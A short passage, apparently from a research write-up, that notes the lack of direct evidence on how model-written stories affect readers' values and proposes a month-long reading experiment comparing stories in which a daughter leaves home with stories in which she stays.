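Neither experiment had people read a story by a model, so neither provides direct evidence of how such stories affect readers. Fiction could have a weaker effect than a conversation because it is not about the reader's own problem, or a stronger one because readers are less likely to argue with it. An experiment could have people read one story a day for a month. Half would get stories in which the daughter leaves home, and half would get otherwise similar stories in which she stays. Measuring their values before the month, at the end and several weeks later would show whether any change lasts.
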